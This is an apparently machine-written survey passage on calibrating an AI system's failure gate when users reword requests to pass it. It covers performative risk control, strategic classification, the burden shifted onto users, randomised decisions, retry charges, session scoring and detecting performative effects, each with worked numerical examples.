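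A τ of 1 is safe here, because raising the threshold by 0.01 brings at most another 1% of cases within reach, and at worst all of them fail. The operator then raises the threshold only to 0.12, since 2% + 1% + 2% = 5%, and the real risk becomes 2.4%. In later rounds the threshold would approach 0.18, where the risk is 4% but 14% of the acted-on cases would fail.

Li and colleagues prove that, with a probability chosen by the operator, every threshold the method deploys keeps the risk within the limit, both before users respond to it and after they have finished responding. The final risk also falls below the limit by no more than a set amount, so the gate is not needlessly strict. If the sample is too small for the required precision, the method automates nothing.

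The proof splits the risk of a new threshold into its risk on the old cases and the change caused by the response. The forecast puts the first part at least τ(t′ − t) below the limit, unless the sample was unusually misleading. If τ is large enough, the response adds at most this amount, so the total risk stays within the limit. The operator divides the allowed chance of error among all the rounds that might be needed, so the guarantee covers the whole process.

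### The credit simulation

Li and colleagues tested the method on a public credit dataset, adjusted so that about 43% of applicants fell seriously behind on repayments. The lender automatically approved applicants with a low predicted risk and sent the rest to a human reviewer. Applicants lowered their predicted risk by 0.3 if that was enough to get them approved. The risk limit was 0.3, each round had 2,000 applicants, and the allowed chance of error was 10%.

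The researchers calculated from the response formula that a τ of 1.38 would be enough. With τ at 1 or 2, almost every run ended with a risk between 0.218 and 0.3, as intended. Bad runs exceeded the allowed 10% only when τ fell below a cutoff between 0.2 and 0.5, so the calculated value may have been three to seven times larger than necessary. A larger τ is safer but requires the operator to take more, smaller steps.

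A limit of 0.3 is very loose, however. It allows up to 30% of all applicants to be approved and later fall behind. At that limit, about 35% of the applicants the lender approved would fall behind, even if it also approved every reliable applicant.

A second version of the method limits the average of the worst 10% of losses. It needs a τ ten times as large for the same response, because the whole effect could fall on that worst tenth. The researchers used 10,000 applicants per round to test this version, because only the 6.4% of applicants who fell behind in the unadjusted data provided information about losses.

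### What the method needs to know

The guarantee holds only if τ is large enough. Li and colleagues could calculate a large enough τ because they had written the response themselves, and they suggest that operators estimate τ from knowledge of their field. Nobody has measured how far users of a failure gate will go to change their scores, so an operator has little to base that estimate on. Choosing a huge τ makes the threshold rise slowly. In the example above, a τ of 10 would let it rise from 0.10 to only 0.102 in the first step.

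An operator could compare the risk before and after each step to see how strongly users have responded so far. But users could still respond more strongly to the next step, for example if the gate begins to admit a kind of request that a large customer cares about.

The method also needs outcomes for cases the system did not handle. To calculate the risk of a looser threshold on current cases, the operator must know whether the cases between the current threshold and the looser one would have failed. The credit dataset included everyone's repayments, so the simulation avoided this problem. An AI operator would need private test runs or audit samples of blocked cases, especially at the start, when the system acts on nothing. The operator could also count every unknown outcome as a failure, which is safe but slows progress.

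Finally, the operator cannot simply replace the risk with the failure rate among admitted cases. The proof requires that the loss on each case never fall as the gate loosens, but this failure rate can fall when newly admitted cases succeed.

### The limit at a sensitivity of 1

In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro bound how far coverage can fall below its target once retraining has settled on a stable predictor. The bound depends on L, the most that the distribution of cases can shift, in total variation distance, per unit of distance between two predictors. If the deployed predictor is a distance d from the stable one, prediction sets calibrated on fresh cases have coverage at the stable point that is at most L × d below the target. With an L of 0.5 and a distance of 0.02, the shortfall is at most 1 percentage point.

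When the response strength L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee both the target set coverage and informative sets for every possible response of that strength. The proof uses two situations that look almost the same. In one, the actual failure rate is always 0.1 percentage points above the operator's forecast, up to a maximum of 99.9%. In the other, it is always 0.1 points below, down to a minimum of 0.1%. After a forecast of 10%, the failure rate is 10.1% or 9.9%, and the operator would need hundreds of thousands of cases to tell which. Yet the forecast matches the actual failure rate only at 99.9% in the first situation and only at 0.1% in the second.

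With more data the operator could tell these two apart, but not if the gap between them were small enough. The only safe choice is to always include both "fail" and "succeed" in the prediction set, and a gate that relied on such sets would never act.

When L is below 1, a guarantee is possible but needs more data, because the response magnifies errors in the data. In the earlier example of a published forecast θ, the failure rate was 0.05 + 0.5θ and settled at 10%. If the 0.05 were really 0.06, the stable rate would be 12%. With a stronger response of 0.01 + 0.9θ, the stable rate is also 10%, but changing the 0.01 to 0.02 raises it to 20%. A one-percentage-point error in the data shifts the stable rate by 1/(1 − L) points, which is 2 points in the first case and 10 in the second.

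The amount of data needed grows with 1/(1 − L)², because halving a sampling error takes four times as many cases. An operator needs 4 times as much data when L is 0.5, about 11 times as much when it is 0.7 and 100 times as much when it is 0.9. If 2,000 cases would otherwise be enough, a pilot that estimated L at between 0.7 and 0.9 would leave the operator unsure whether to collect about 22,000 cases or 200,000.

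In simulations with L up to 0.7, the number of cases needed was close to 107/(1 − L)² + 97, or about 200 cases without any response and 1,300 at an L of 0.7. Only the first term depends on L, so its elevenfold increase raises the total about sixfold. Mahrous and Di Pietro also simulated borrowers who change their features in response to a credit model. With calibration on historical data, coverage fell well below 90% as the response grew. Retraining and then calibrating on fresh cases kept coverage close to 90% but widened the prediction intervals.

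The limit at 1 is a worst case over all responses of a given strength, so an operator who knows more about its users may still have a way to give a guarantee. The limit also applies to the stable point, which the operator may not have reached. A fresh calibration is valid for the predictor in use whatever L is, but this assumes that people respond to the predictor and not to the calibrated cutoff. With a gate, the cutoff decides who gets through, so people respond to it too.

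Mahrous and Di Pietro contrast their limit with a 2025 result by Juan Perdomo, who proved that an operator can always make predicted probabilities match outcomes across many subgroups, however people respond. Such calibration would help a gate, but calibrated scores can still be uninformative, like those of the predictor that gives every case 0.5.

### How to calculate L for a threshold

Mahrous and Di Pietro derive L for a lender that approves everyone above a credit score. Getting a loan changes an applicant's chance of default by a fixed amount. Moving the score required for approval changes the decision only for applicants between the old and new requirements. The total variation distance is therefore at most the share of applicants in that range multiplied by the effect of the loan. Dividing by the size of the move gives

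L = effect of the decision × density of cases near the threshold.

An AI gate could work the same way if users stopped checking answers that it let through. Suppose this raises the chance of failure by 10 percentage points. If scores are evenly spread, moving the threshold by 0.01 changes the decision for 1% of cases and the outcome for 0.1% of all cases, so L is 0.1. If half of all cases had scores within a range of 0.1 around the threshold, the density of scores there would be 5 and L would be 0.5. If the effect were also 20 points instead of 10, L would reach 1.

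L depends on the units of the score. If the operator expressed scores as percentages, L would be 100 times smaller even though the users had not changed. A limit of exactly 1 makes sense for a forecast of the failure rate because the forecast and the outcome are on the same scale. For a threshold, the operator would also need to know how far retraining moves it when the cases change by a given amount.

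### Users who gather at the threshold

The lending formula assumes that nobody changes their score. For people who do, Mahrous and Di Pietro argue that if each person's features change smoothly with the classifier, the total variation distance is small too, and L equals the fastest rate at which anyone's features change. This step does not hold in general, because small individual changes guarantee a small Wasserstein distance but can produce a large total variation distance if many people have the same features.

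In the gaming example, a tenth of all requests sit exactly at the threshold and move whenever it does, so L has no upper limit. Users' responses are not smooth either, since a user whose score is just too high to reach the threshold does nothing until the threshold loosens slightly and makes it worthwhile to lower the score by the full 0.1.

The paper's worked example avoids both problems because people in it gain steadily from a higher score, so they all move by the same amount and nobody stops at a threshold. Even then, L depends on how spread out the scores are. If scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, moving everyone by 0.01 gives a total variation distance of about 0.04. With a standard deviation of 0.02, the same move gives about 0.20, so L is five times larger even though each person's score changes at the same rate.

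Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, prove that fully informed people facing a yes-or-no decision produce such a jump in the distribution unless nobody responds. They also show that if even a small, randomly chosen share of people do not respond, this model has no stable classifier, so there would be no stable point at which a guarantee could hold.

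They doubt that most real populations behave this way. US credit scores from 2003 showed no jump at 620, a common cutoff for the best loan rates. Restaurant ratings on Yelp showed no significant jump at the points where the site rounds to the next half star, although restaurants had a reason to post fake reviews. New York school exams had jumps at the pass marks because teachers adjusted marks, and the jumps disappeared after the grading rules changed. Local officials collected the data for the Colombian poverty score, which also had a jump at its threshold. Sharp clusters seem most likely when someone knows the exact rule and controls the score, as a developer with access to the predictor might.

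Jagadeesan and colleagues propose an alternative in which each person responds to a slightly wrong idea of the rule, which spreads the cluster out and makes the overall response smooth. If users' guesses about a threshold had a standard deviation of 0.02, the cluster would add about 2 percentage points to the total variation distance when the threshold moved by 0.01, instead of 10. That is still an L of about 2. The standard deviation would have to exceed 0.04 for the cluster alone to contribute less than 1 to L.

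Performative Risk Control handles clusters better, even though they violate its formal assumption. That assumption limits the response to any change in the threshold, but the proof uses only the effect of loosening it. When the threshold rises from 0.10 to 0.12, the users clustered at 0.10 get through either way, so only newcomers add to the risk. Problems can arise if outside changes push the risk above the limit and the operator has to tighten the threshold. On the old data, a slightly stricter threshold seems to remove the whole cluster, but those users adjust to the new threshold and still get through.

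### When the system causes the change itself

An operator knows much more about a change in its own system than about its users. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this knowledge to decide how far a newly trained system may depart from an old one known to be safe. A policy here is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The method limits how many times more likely any action can be under the new policy than under the old one.

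Suppose an old coding agent runs a risky type of command in 2% of tasks. Half of those commands cause harm and nothing else does, so harm occurs in 1% of tasks. A new agent would use the command in 20% of tasks. If the operator caps the ratio of new to old probabilities at 3, the combined policy uses the command in 6% of tasks before rescaling and 7% after, so harm occurs in 3.5%. The operator can calculate this from the old agent's records by counting each task with the risky command 3.5 times.

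The operator starts with a very low cap, which keeps the system close to the old policy, and raises it until the estimated risk would exceed the limit. Each estimate allows for the worst possible outcome on the next case. Prinster and colleagues prove that the average loss stays within the limit, apart from a term that depends on how much the chosen cap would change if one past case were different. The cap also prevents large ratios by changing the policy itself. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that large ratios may require larger calibration samples, and that cutting them off in the calculation introduces bias.

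In one test, a small language model proposed sequences for a simulated protein design task. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. The method kept that share near the chosen limit, and moderate limits improved the best design found, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. A related method from the same work filtered claims in medical answers and kept the share of false claims that remained at or below the target. That share resembles the failure rate among the cases a gate lets through, but nobody in the test was responding to the filter.

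Conformal policy control suits an operator who retrains a model and wants to limit how much its behaviour changes. It requires a safe policy to start from, known probabilities for each action and an unchanged mix of situations. If users reword their requests, that mix changes, and the old agent's records no longer represent it. Prinster and colleagues say that the operator may then have to recalibrate or accept some loss of control.

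Their guarantee is also an average over possible calibration samples, so a method that gave a 3% failure rate in nine deployments out of ten and 23% in the tenth would meet a 5% limit. In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) aim instead to keep the risk within the limit with high probability in each round. They also point out that the exact weights the earlier guarantee needs for past cases are impractical to compute, and they offer a faster approximation. Their high-probability guarantee holds only as the amount of data approaches infinity, and they still assume that the situations come independently from one unchanging source.

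Methods for robots and self-driving cars can account for surroundings that react to the machine. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, consider a car whose driving affects how pedestrians move. The car starts with a safety distance large enough for any reaction. After each round, the operator recalibrates the distance from recorded movements and adds a margin for how much the next change in driving could affect the pedestrians. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses a similar margin, because a threshold calibrated under one policy is not directly valid for the next.

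This is close to Performative Risk Control, and it also needs a known limit on the reaction. Limits on walking speed and acceleration can help an engineer estimate how far a pedestrian will move in the next few seconds. An operator has no comparable limit for users, because one person who finds a wording that passes the gate can share it with thousands of others.

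## How should a gate be set when users will respond, and who bears the cost?

An operator who expects users to reword their requests can choose a threshold that will meet the operator's target after the rewording. The operator has to guess how much rewording users will do, and a stricter threshold makes some people work for access they would otherwise have had.

### Correcting the threshold in advance

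In the running example, scores are spread evenly, users can lower theirs by up to 0.1, and the operator wants at most 10% of acted-on cases to fail. If users reword their requests to get past the gate, a threshold of t lets through every request with a real risk of up to t + 0.1. The average risk of those requests is half that maximum, so keeping the average at 0.1 means t + 0.1 must equal 0.2, which gives a threshold of 0.10. The retraining example reached the same threshold by trial and error. This threshold restores the original 20% coverage, but half of the users served must now reword their requests to get what they had before.

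If users improve their requests, the threshold can be higher. With a reach r of 0.1, the earlier formula for the failure rate, t(t/2 + r)/(t + r), equals 0.1 when t² = 0.02, so t is about 0.141. Coverage rises to 24.1%, and the system succeeds on 2,173 requests instead of 1,800.

An operator who guesses the response wrongly will miss the target in one direction or the other:

| Threshold | Failure rate if nobody rewords | If users improve | If users game |
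|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5.0% | 7.5% | 10.0% |
| 0.141 | 7.1% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| 0.20 | 10.0% | 13.3% | 15.0% |

A threshold of 0.10 is safe in all three cases. But if no users reword their requests, it blocks 1,000 requests that a threshold of 0.20 would have allowed, 850 of which would have succeeded.

If users can lower their scores by 0.3 without reducing the real risk, no threshold meets the target. Even a threshold of zero accepts requests with real risks of up to 0.3, and 15% of them fail. The operator would then need a score that is harder to game. If the same users improved their requests instead, a threshold of 0.116 would meet the target with 41.6% coverage.

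### The burden on users who would have passed anyway

Suppose that getting through the gate is worth 1 to a user and that lowering a score by 0.1 takes effort worth 1. With a threshold of 0.20, 1,000 users game the gate, and their effort averages 0.5 each. Correcting the threshold to 0.10 leaves both figures unchanged, so the total effort is the same, but it shifts from people who were gaining access to people who are trying to keep it.

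*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) measures this kind of cost as "social burden", the average cost that people who deserve acceptance would have to incur to be accepted, whether or not they would find it worthwhile. For a gate, those people are the users whose requests would succeed. In the gaming example, tightening the threshold from 0.20 to 0.10 raises the social burden from 1.71 to 2.43. Both figures exceed 1 because they include many users with high scores who would never reword their requests.

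Milli and colleagues prove that when the effort of gaming depends only on how far people raise their apparent chance of a good outcome, any rule that is more accurate under gaming than the best rule designed for honest applicants also imposes a higher burden. They argue that institutions should often choose a rule between that one and the rule that is most accurate under gaming. In the running example, a threshold of 0.15 would make only 500 of the original users reword, but 12.5% of acted-on cases would fail. An operator who has promised a 10% failure rate can't accept more failures to reduce the burden on users. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) offers a way to set the balance during training, by adding a term for the social effects of the rule.

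The burden also falls unevenly. If one group must spend twice as much as another to make the same change, its burden is twice as large, and tightening the threshold widens the gap. A gap can arise even with equal costs if deserving members of one group tend to have worse scores. In 301,536 US credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. Raising the threshold widened the gap in burden under every cost per point they assumed, but they did not observe what borrowers spent.

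In one of their examples, grammatical errors in a job application may be a sign of carelessness in a native speaker but not in someone writing in a second language. An AI gate whose failure score counts clumsy wording as a sign of a difficult task could misjudge requests from second-language writers in the same way.

Some users may not respond. Suppose half of the users can lower their risk scores by 0.1 by rewording, and the other half don't know how. The operator can still meet the 10% target with a threshold of 0.137. Compared with an uncorrected gate that nobody games, this threshold blocks 317 more users who did not reword and admits 183 more who did, even though those 183 all have higher real risks than the 317.

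Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, ask what an employer should do when applicants differ widely in how much effort they need to polish their applications. They compare rules by the value of the resulting hires minus the effort applicants put in. As the differences between applicants grow, the best rule approaches ignoring polished materials and selecting on qualifications and work history alone. This holds even when compared with complicated rules that offer applicants a menu of chances.

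Qian and Yu also propose a two-track rule that captures most of the remaining value. The employer admits people with strong records directly and gives some of the others the option of qualifying through a report. An AI operator could similarly let through routine types of task on which the system has a good record, and ask for more information only when a case is borderline. However, Qian and Yu assume that polishing adds nothing to an applicant's quality, whereas better wording can make a request to an AI system more likely to succeed. An operator who ignored wording altogether would lose some of that benefit.

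Their analysis also shows why an operator can't judge the burden from its own results. An employer who cares only about the quality of its hires may have no preference between two rules that select the same people, even if one imposes a burden on applicants almost as great as the value of the job and the other imposes none.

### Abstaining on borderline cases

Alkarmi and colleagues study a classifier that can abstain from judging borderline cases. They prove that this option never hurts an institution that uses it optimally, since the institution can always choose not to abstain. The option is less favourable for applicants.

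In their main example, each applicant has a feature x spread evenly between −2 and 2, and everyone with a positive x is qualified. The classifier accepts anyone who displays an x of at least 0. Applicants can change the x they display but not their real qualifications, and the largest change worth making is 1.5. The institution's loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0.3 for abstaining.

Without abstention, every unqualified applicant with an x between −1.5 and 0 moves to 0 and gets in. They make up 1.5/4, or 37.5%, of the population, so the average loss is 0.375. The optimal policy is to abstain whenever the displayed x is between −1.5 and 1.5. An applicant must then display 1.5 to get in, which is too far for any unqualified applicant to move. The institution now abstains on the 37.5% it used to admit wrongly. Each abstention counts as a loss of 0.3, so the average loss falls to 0.1125.

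But the qualified applicants with an x between 0 and 1.5, who also make up 37.5% of the population, now have to move to 1.5. With the paper's quadratic costs, their average cost is a third of the value of acceptance, the same as it was for the unqualified applicants before. Abstention has again moved the effort from one group to the other.

Much of the benefit of abstention arises because Alkarmi and colleagues keep the classifier's cutoff fixed at 0. If the institution could move it to 1.5, it would still accept all the qualified applicants and would reject all the unqualified ones, so the loss would be zero. Abstention is more useful when an operator can't change the underlying classifier or when the cases are truly uncertain. In simulations with noisy labels, though, it did less to reduce the harm from manipulation as the noise grew.

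Abstention can also increase manipulation by unqualified applicants when the displayed feature is easy to change. With a reach of 3 and the same abstention cost, the institution accepts only applicants who display the maximum value of 2. Half as many unqualified applicants manipulate their features, but those who do move them 2.5 units on average instead of 1, so total movement rises by a quarter. Abstention starts to increase total movement at a reach of about 2.8, or about 2.3 if the abstention cost is 0.5 or more. At a reach of 3, the institution's loss still falls from 0.5 to 0.325, so an operator that measured only its own errors would count this as a success.

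### When users can retry or leave

An operator can send a request to a stronger model instead of refusing it. *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (Mahmood, 2026) analyses a provider with a fast standard model and a slower reasoning model. If the standard model fails, the user either gives up or tries again. The provider moves a user who tries again to the reasoning model with probability s, which it chose in advance.

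Suppose a solved task is worth 1 to the user. The standard model succeeds 30% of the time and each try costs the user 0.4 in delay, so one try is worth 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. The reasoning model succeeds 80% of the time with a delay cost of 0.5, so one try is worth 0.3. A user who reaches it needs 1/0.8 = 1.25 tries on average, which makes reaching it worth 0.375. After a failure, another round with the standard model is worthwhile only if

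0.375s − 0.1(1 − s) ≥ 0,

which means that s must be at least 0.1/0.475, or about 21%. Below that, users leave after the first failure.

Suppose the provider also pays 0.1 for each try with the standard model and 0.4 for each try with the reasoning model, and loses 1 in future business for each abandoned task.

| Provider's policy | What the user does | Provider's cost | User's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
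| Standard model, no escalation | Leaves after one failure | 0.80 | −0.10 |
| Standard model, 21% chance of escalation | Stays until the task is solved | 0.39 | −0.10 |
| Reasoning model from the start | Stays until the task is solved | 0.50 | 0.375 |

The second policy is best for the provider, but the user would much prefer the third. The second gives users just enough hope of escalation to keep them trying, and the delays cancel out everything they gain from the solution. The provider would do even better to offer no escalation and let users leave if its penalty for an abandoned task were less than about 0.41.

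Mahmood also finds that a provider may profit from slowing its models down. When users pay a flat subscription fee, each retry costs the provider money but brings in no extra revenue. If an abandoned task costs the provider less than the computing needed to solve it with either model, the provider saves money by making both models so slow that users give up. Mahmood suggests that users could prevent this by cancelling their subscriptions or by choosing the model themselves.

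Letting users choose how much reasoning they get protects only those who make the choice. Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu (2026), in *Keep, Customize, or Exit*, model a service where users can accept a default amount of reasoning, set their own or leave. If users see no convenience in keeping the default, they end up with the amount that suits them best, whatever the default is. If they value the convenience, the provider can steer them towards an amount that suits the provider better. The model has one fully informed user, and real users who don't know how much reasoning a task needs would probably be easier to steer.

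Mahmood's model also assumes that users know the success rates and the chance of escalation, and that each try is independent of the last. In the model, a task is solved only when the answer is right, which leaves out users who accept a confident wrong answer as correct. A provider that learned about failures only from complaints would have even less reason to escalate.

### How speed decides who leads

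A corrected threshold assumes that the operator moves first and then leaves the gate alone while users adjust. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows that who moves first depends on how quickly each side adapts. An operator that updates much more slowly than users adapt is the leader, because users treat its rule as fixed. An operator that retrains much faster becomes the follower, because users can choose their behaviour knowing how it will affect the next model. The paper cites ride-hailing drivers who logged off together to trigger higher prices and then logged back on.

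Both the operator and the users can do better when the users lead and the operator follows. In one example, users shift a feature to raise their predicted score, and the operator fits a linear regression. The feature's true effect is 1, and users can shift it by up to 2. If the operator leads, its average loss is 0.40 above the unavoidable minimum, and users gain 0.40 on average. If the users lead, the operator's excess loss falls to 0.25 and the users' average gain rises to 0.50. The users then shift the feature by only 1, because a larger shift would make the retrained model give it less weight.

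That restraint requires users to act as a group. One person who games a gate has almost no effect on its next version and so has no reason to hold back. A developer who supplies a large share of the requests might have one. The result also depends on the score being smooth. With a hard threshold, frequent retraining produced the cycle described earlier, and the gate missed its target in ten of eleven rounds. For a threshold gate, choosing a corrected threshold and keeping it fixed seems safer than retraining repeatedly as users adapt.

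### Keeping the rule secret

If users don't know how the score works, they can't deliberately lower it. A threshold of 0.20 then gives a 10% failure rate and 20% coverage, and nobody wastes effort on gaming. This is the best outcome available when users would game the score if they could, but it lasts only until they work out how to lower it.

Secrecy works badly with a corrected threshold. Choosing a threshold of 0.10 means assuming that users with real risks between 0.10 and 0.20 will reword their requests. If secrecy keeps them from learning how, the gate blocks them all and coverage falls to 10%.

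In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of hiding a classifier's rule, using 20,222 loan requests from the lending site Prosper. They simulated applicants who had to infer the rule of a gaming-resistant classifier from a sample of past decisions. Compared with publishing the rule, hiding it raised the error by about 9 percentage points when applicants saw few decisions, and still by about 4 points when they saw 4,096. The paper calls this increase the "price of opacity". With small samples, about half of the qualified applicants who would have passed under a public rule were rejected. Applicants with few connections on the site had less to learn from. One would have been approved with her original details, but she changed them after seeing mostly rejections among her contacts and was denied the loan.

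Ghalme and colleagues also found cases in which secrecy improved accuracy. For an AI gate, secrecy is likely to work least well against the people with the most to gain from gaming it. A developer can learn a lot about the score by testing a hundred templates, while someone who makes one request a month learns almost nothing.

An operator can also disclose only part of the rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) shows that truthful but incomplete information can make a classifier more accurate if it helps qualified people pass but is not enough for unqualified people to do the same.

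### Making some decisions at random

A hard threshold encourages rewording because a tiny change in the score can turn a certain refusal into a certain pass. The operator could instead make the chance of acting fall gradually, from 100% at a score of 0.15 to zero at 0.25. Within that range, lowering a score by 0.01 raises the chance of getting through by 10 percentage points. In the running example, that gain exactly offsets the effort of rewording, so a slightly wider range would leave nobody with a reason to reword. Coverage under the gradual rule is 20% and the failure rate is 10.2%, compared with a 15% failure rate for a hard threshold of 0.20 when users reword to get through.

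The drawback of randomizing the gate is that it sometimes blocks a request scored 0.16 and lets through one scored 0.24. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) studies the trade-off between losing efficiency and preventing gaming, and suggests that randomness may also reduce differences between groups when some can game the score more easily than others.

In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, Geary and Gouk (2025) consider choosing at random between whole classifiers. The best random mixture is never worse than the best single classifier, because the operator could always put all the probability on that one. They give conditions under which a mixture is strictly better, chiefly that several equally good classifiers exist and people can't game them all with the same change. Suppose getting through is worth 1 to a user, and gaming either of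 two predictors takes effort equivalent to 0.6. With one known predictor, gaming is worthwhile. If the gate picks one of the two at random, gaming only one gives a 50% chance of passing, which is worth 0.5 and so less than the effort. Gaming both takes effort equivalent to 1.2, which is more than getting through is worth.

The proof of strict improvement assumes that people's best response to a classifier is the one that causes it the most errors. That is reasonable if only unqualified people respond. Under a strict rule, qualified people also have to respond to pass, and confusing them can add errors, as it did in the loan experiment.

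Geary and Gouk draw a new classifier for every decision, so users who keep trying get several chances to be judged by the predictor they have gamed. The operator should instead make one draw per task, as with the random release of blocked cases. Even then, two people with identical requests may get different treatment, which is hard to explain to the one who was refused. Geary and Gouk acknowledge that existing regulations may restrict random decisions in some fields.

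### Charging for retries

In the earlier retry example, 20% of requests would fail however users worded them, and each check passed 10% of those and 90% of the rest. A user who doesn't know which kind of request they have has a 74% chance of passing on the first try, 35% on the second and 14% on the third. If the effort of each retry offsets a fifth of the benefit of getting through, the second try is worthwhile and the third is not. When users stop after two tries, the failure rate among requests that pass is 4.6%, compared with 9.3% after five tries, and only 80 of the 8,000 good requests never get through.

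Late retries are also inefficient for the operator. The first round takes about 1.4 checks per success, and the third takes about 24. *The Retry Tax* (2026) makes the related point that when a system stops at its first success, its spending depends on which attempts it reaches.

A charge may also improve first attempts. *Effort Matters in Score-Based Admissions* (Ling, Sen and Ziani, 2026) models students who can retake a university entrance test. In the model, a higher cost of retaking makes students prepare more for the first sitting, because they can't rely as much on a second chance. The model also shows that a policy of counting the best results favours wealthier students, who can afford more attempts.

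A fee for rewording an AI request would have the same drawback, and in the example 800 of the 2,600 people who needed a second try had good requests. A short delay would be less unfair to people with little money, but it would do little to stop automated requests. A limit on the number of tries treats everyone alike but also stops users who have just found the missing detail.

### Judging the whole session

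An ordinary gate doesn't take earlier refusals into account, so a user who keeps rewording a refused request needs to pass only once by chance. *Efficient candidate screening under multiple tests and implications for fairness* (2019) analyses an employer that combines the results of several tests and decides after each one whether to accept, reject or test again. An operator could treat a series of rewordings in the same way.

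In the retry example, the odds that a new request is good are 4 to 1. If errors are independent, each pass multiplies the odds by 9 and each refusal divides them by 9. A pass on the first try gives odds of 36 to 1, or a failure rate of 2.7%. A refusal followed by a pass brings the odds back to 4 to 1, so 20% of those requests would fail, yet an ordinary gate lets them through. If the operator instead waits until the odds reach 36 to 1, which takes one more pass than refusals, the failure rate stays at 2.7% no matter how many times users try. Every good request still gets through eventually, after an average of 1.25 submissions, compared with 1.11 with the ordinary gate.

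This gives a much better result than a charge or a limit, and it burdens honest users very little. It relies on the gate's errors being independent, so the operator would need to require more passes if the gate tends to repeat its mistakes. The gate also has to detect when two submissions concern the same task, which is difficult if people start a new conversation or open another account.

Session scoring can be unfair to users who improve their requests. Someone who adds a missing document after a refusal has effectively made a new request, and the operator can infer little about it from the earlier refusal. The operator could give earlier refusals less weight when the new version contains new facts, but that would give users a reason to invent facts.

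### Telling users what is missing

The corrected thresholds show how much an operator gains if it can turn gaming into improvement. Suppose better guidance lets users lower their scores by 0.2 instead of 0.1 by rewording. If the changes are improvements, a threshold of 0.124 meets the 10% failure target and coverage rises from 24.1% to 32.4%. If they are gaming, the operator has to cut the threshold to zero to meet the same target, and nearly everyone the system serves has to reword first. The same guidance can therefore be the best or the worst of these measures, depending on whether it leads to improvement or gaming.

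An operator may give too little guidance if it looks only at the next reply. *GTAlign*, a 2025 paper on training assistants with game theory, illustrates this with assumed payoffs. The assistant gets a payoff of 1 for answering a vague question directly and 0 for a turn in which it asks for clarification. But once the user clarifies the question, the assistant and the user can each reach 3.

Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2020), in *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior*, study explanations that tell people what to change to get a better decision, assuming that people will use them strategically. Even with a fixed decision rule, finding the best set of explanations is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Their algorithms, including one that chooses the rule and the explanations together, did better than several alternatives on lending and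 credit card data. An operator who starts giving advice should reconsider the threshold too, since the advice changes which users can reach it.

The safest advice names a fact the system needs to do the task, such as which year's accounts to use or which folder to delete. Telling users that longer requests score better would invite padding. Even a request for facts can go wrong, because a user who doesn't know the year may guess. The guess will lower the score, although the answer is still likely to be wrong. Where results are easy to check, the operator can run the original and revised versions of some requests and drop any advice that lowers scores more than it lowers failures.

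## How can an operator tell whether the gate caused the shift?

Corrected thresholds, session scoring and advice to users all depend on how people respond to the gate, which ordinary logs rarely show. Suppose that a month after deploying a gate with a threshold of 0.20, an operator finds 1,000 extra requests scored exactly 0.20, a quarter of which fail. Users may have reworded their requests to get through, or a new customer may have signed up with a template that happens to score 0.20 and that the predictor misjudges. The logs could look the same in both cases. But lowering the threshold to 0.19 would block the new customer's requests, whereas users who had reworded theirs would do so again to score 0.19.

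### Why comparing before and after is not enough

A before-and-after comparison counts ordinary drift as part of the gate's effect. Fybish and Susnjak note that feedback may become visible only after a model has been in use for some time, but waiting longer also allows more time for unrelated changes.

Automatic drift detectors have the same limitation. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, 2026) points out that most definitions count any change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes as drift, regardless of which part of the underlying process changed. In Barboza's simulations, different causes left different patterns in the data, but an operator would need to know in advance which pattern its own users would leave.

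Detectors can also prompt the wrong reaction. *What Changed?* (2026) benchmarked several detectors after tuning them to raise no false alarms on unchanging data. The ones that monitor a model's errors still raised alarms when only the inputs had shifted, which wrongly implied that the model needed retraining.

### When ordinary logs reveal the effect of a score

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) works out when logs can be used to infer how a case would have turned out with a different prediction. In the paper's model, a prediction can change the outcome but not the features of the case. The main obstacle is that a predictor normally gives each case only one score.

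Suppose a request of difficulty x fails with probability ax + bs, where s is its score and b is the effect of the score itself. Reviewers might, for example, put less effort into requests that they expect to fail. If the predictor always sets s equal to x, the failure rate in the logs equals x. This fits both a = 1 and b = 0, where the score has no effect, and a = b = 0.5. A new predictor that halved every score would leave the failure rate unchanged in the first case and cut it by a quarter in the second. The operator cannot distinguish the two cases by collecting more data from the old predictor.

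Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that the effect can be recovered under any of three conditions:

- **Randomised predictions.** If the operator adds random noise to the scores, equally difficult requests get different scores, and any systematic difference in their failure rates comes from the scores. The noise must cover every score that a new predictor might give to the same request.
- **An overparameterised predictor.** This is a predictor more complicated than the direct relation between features and outcomes. If difficulty affects failure in a straight line but the score also depends on x², any curve in the failure rate must come from the score. The operator has to assume that the direct relation is simple.
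- **Discrete outputs.** Requests scored 0.199 and 0.201 are almost identical, but a gate passes one and blocks the other. A jump in outcomes at the threshold therefore reveals the effect of the decision. Applying that estimate far from the threshold requires the assumption that the decision affects all requests equally.

All three results require a record of the prediction that people or systems acted on, and the record helps only if one of the conditions holds. In simulations based on US census data, a model that had the old predictions among its inputs accurately forecast outcomes under a new predictor when a condition held. When none held, its forecasts were worse than they were without the old predictions.

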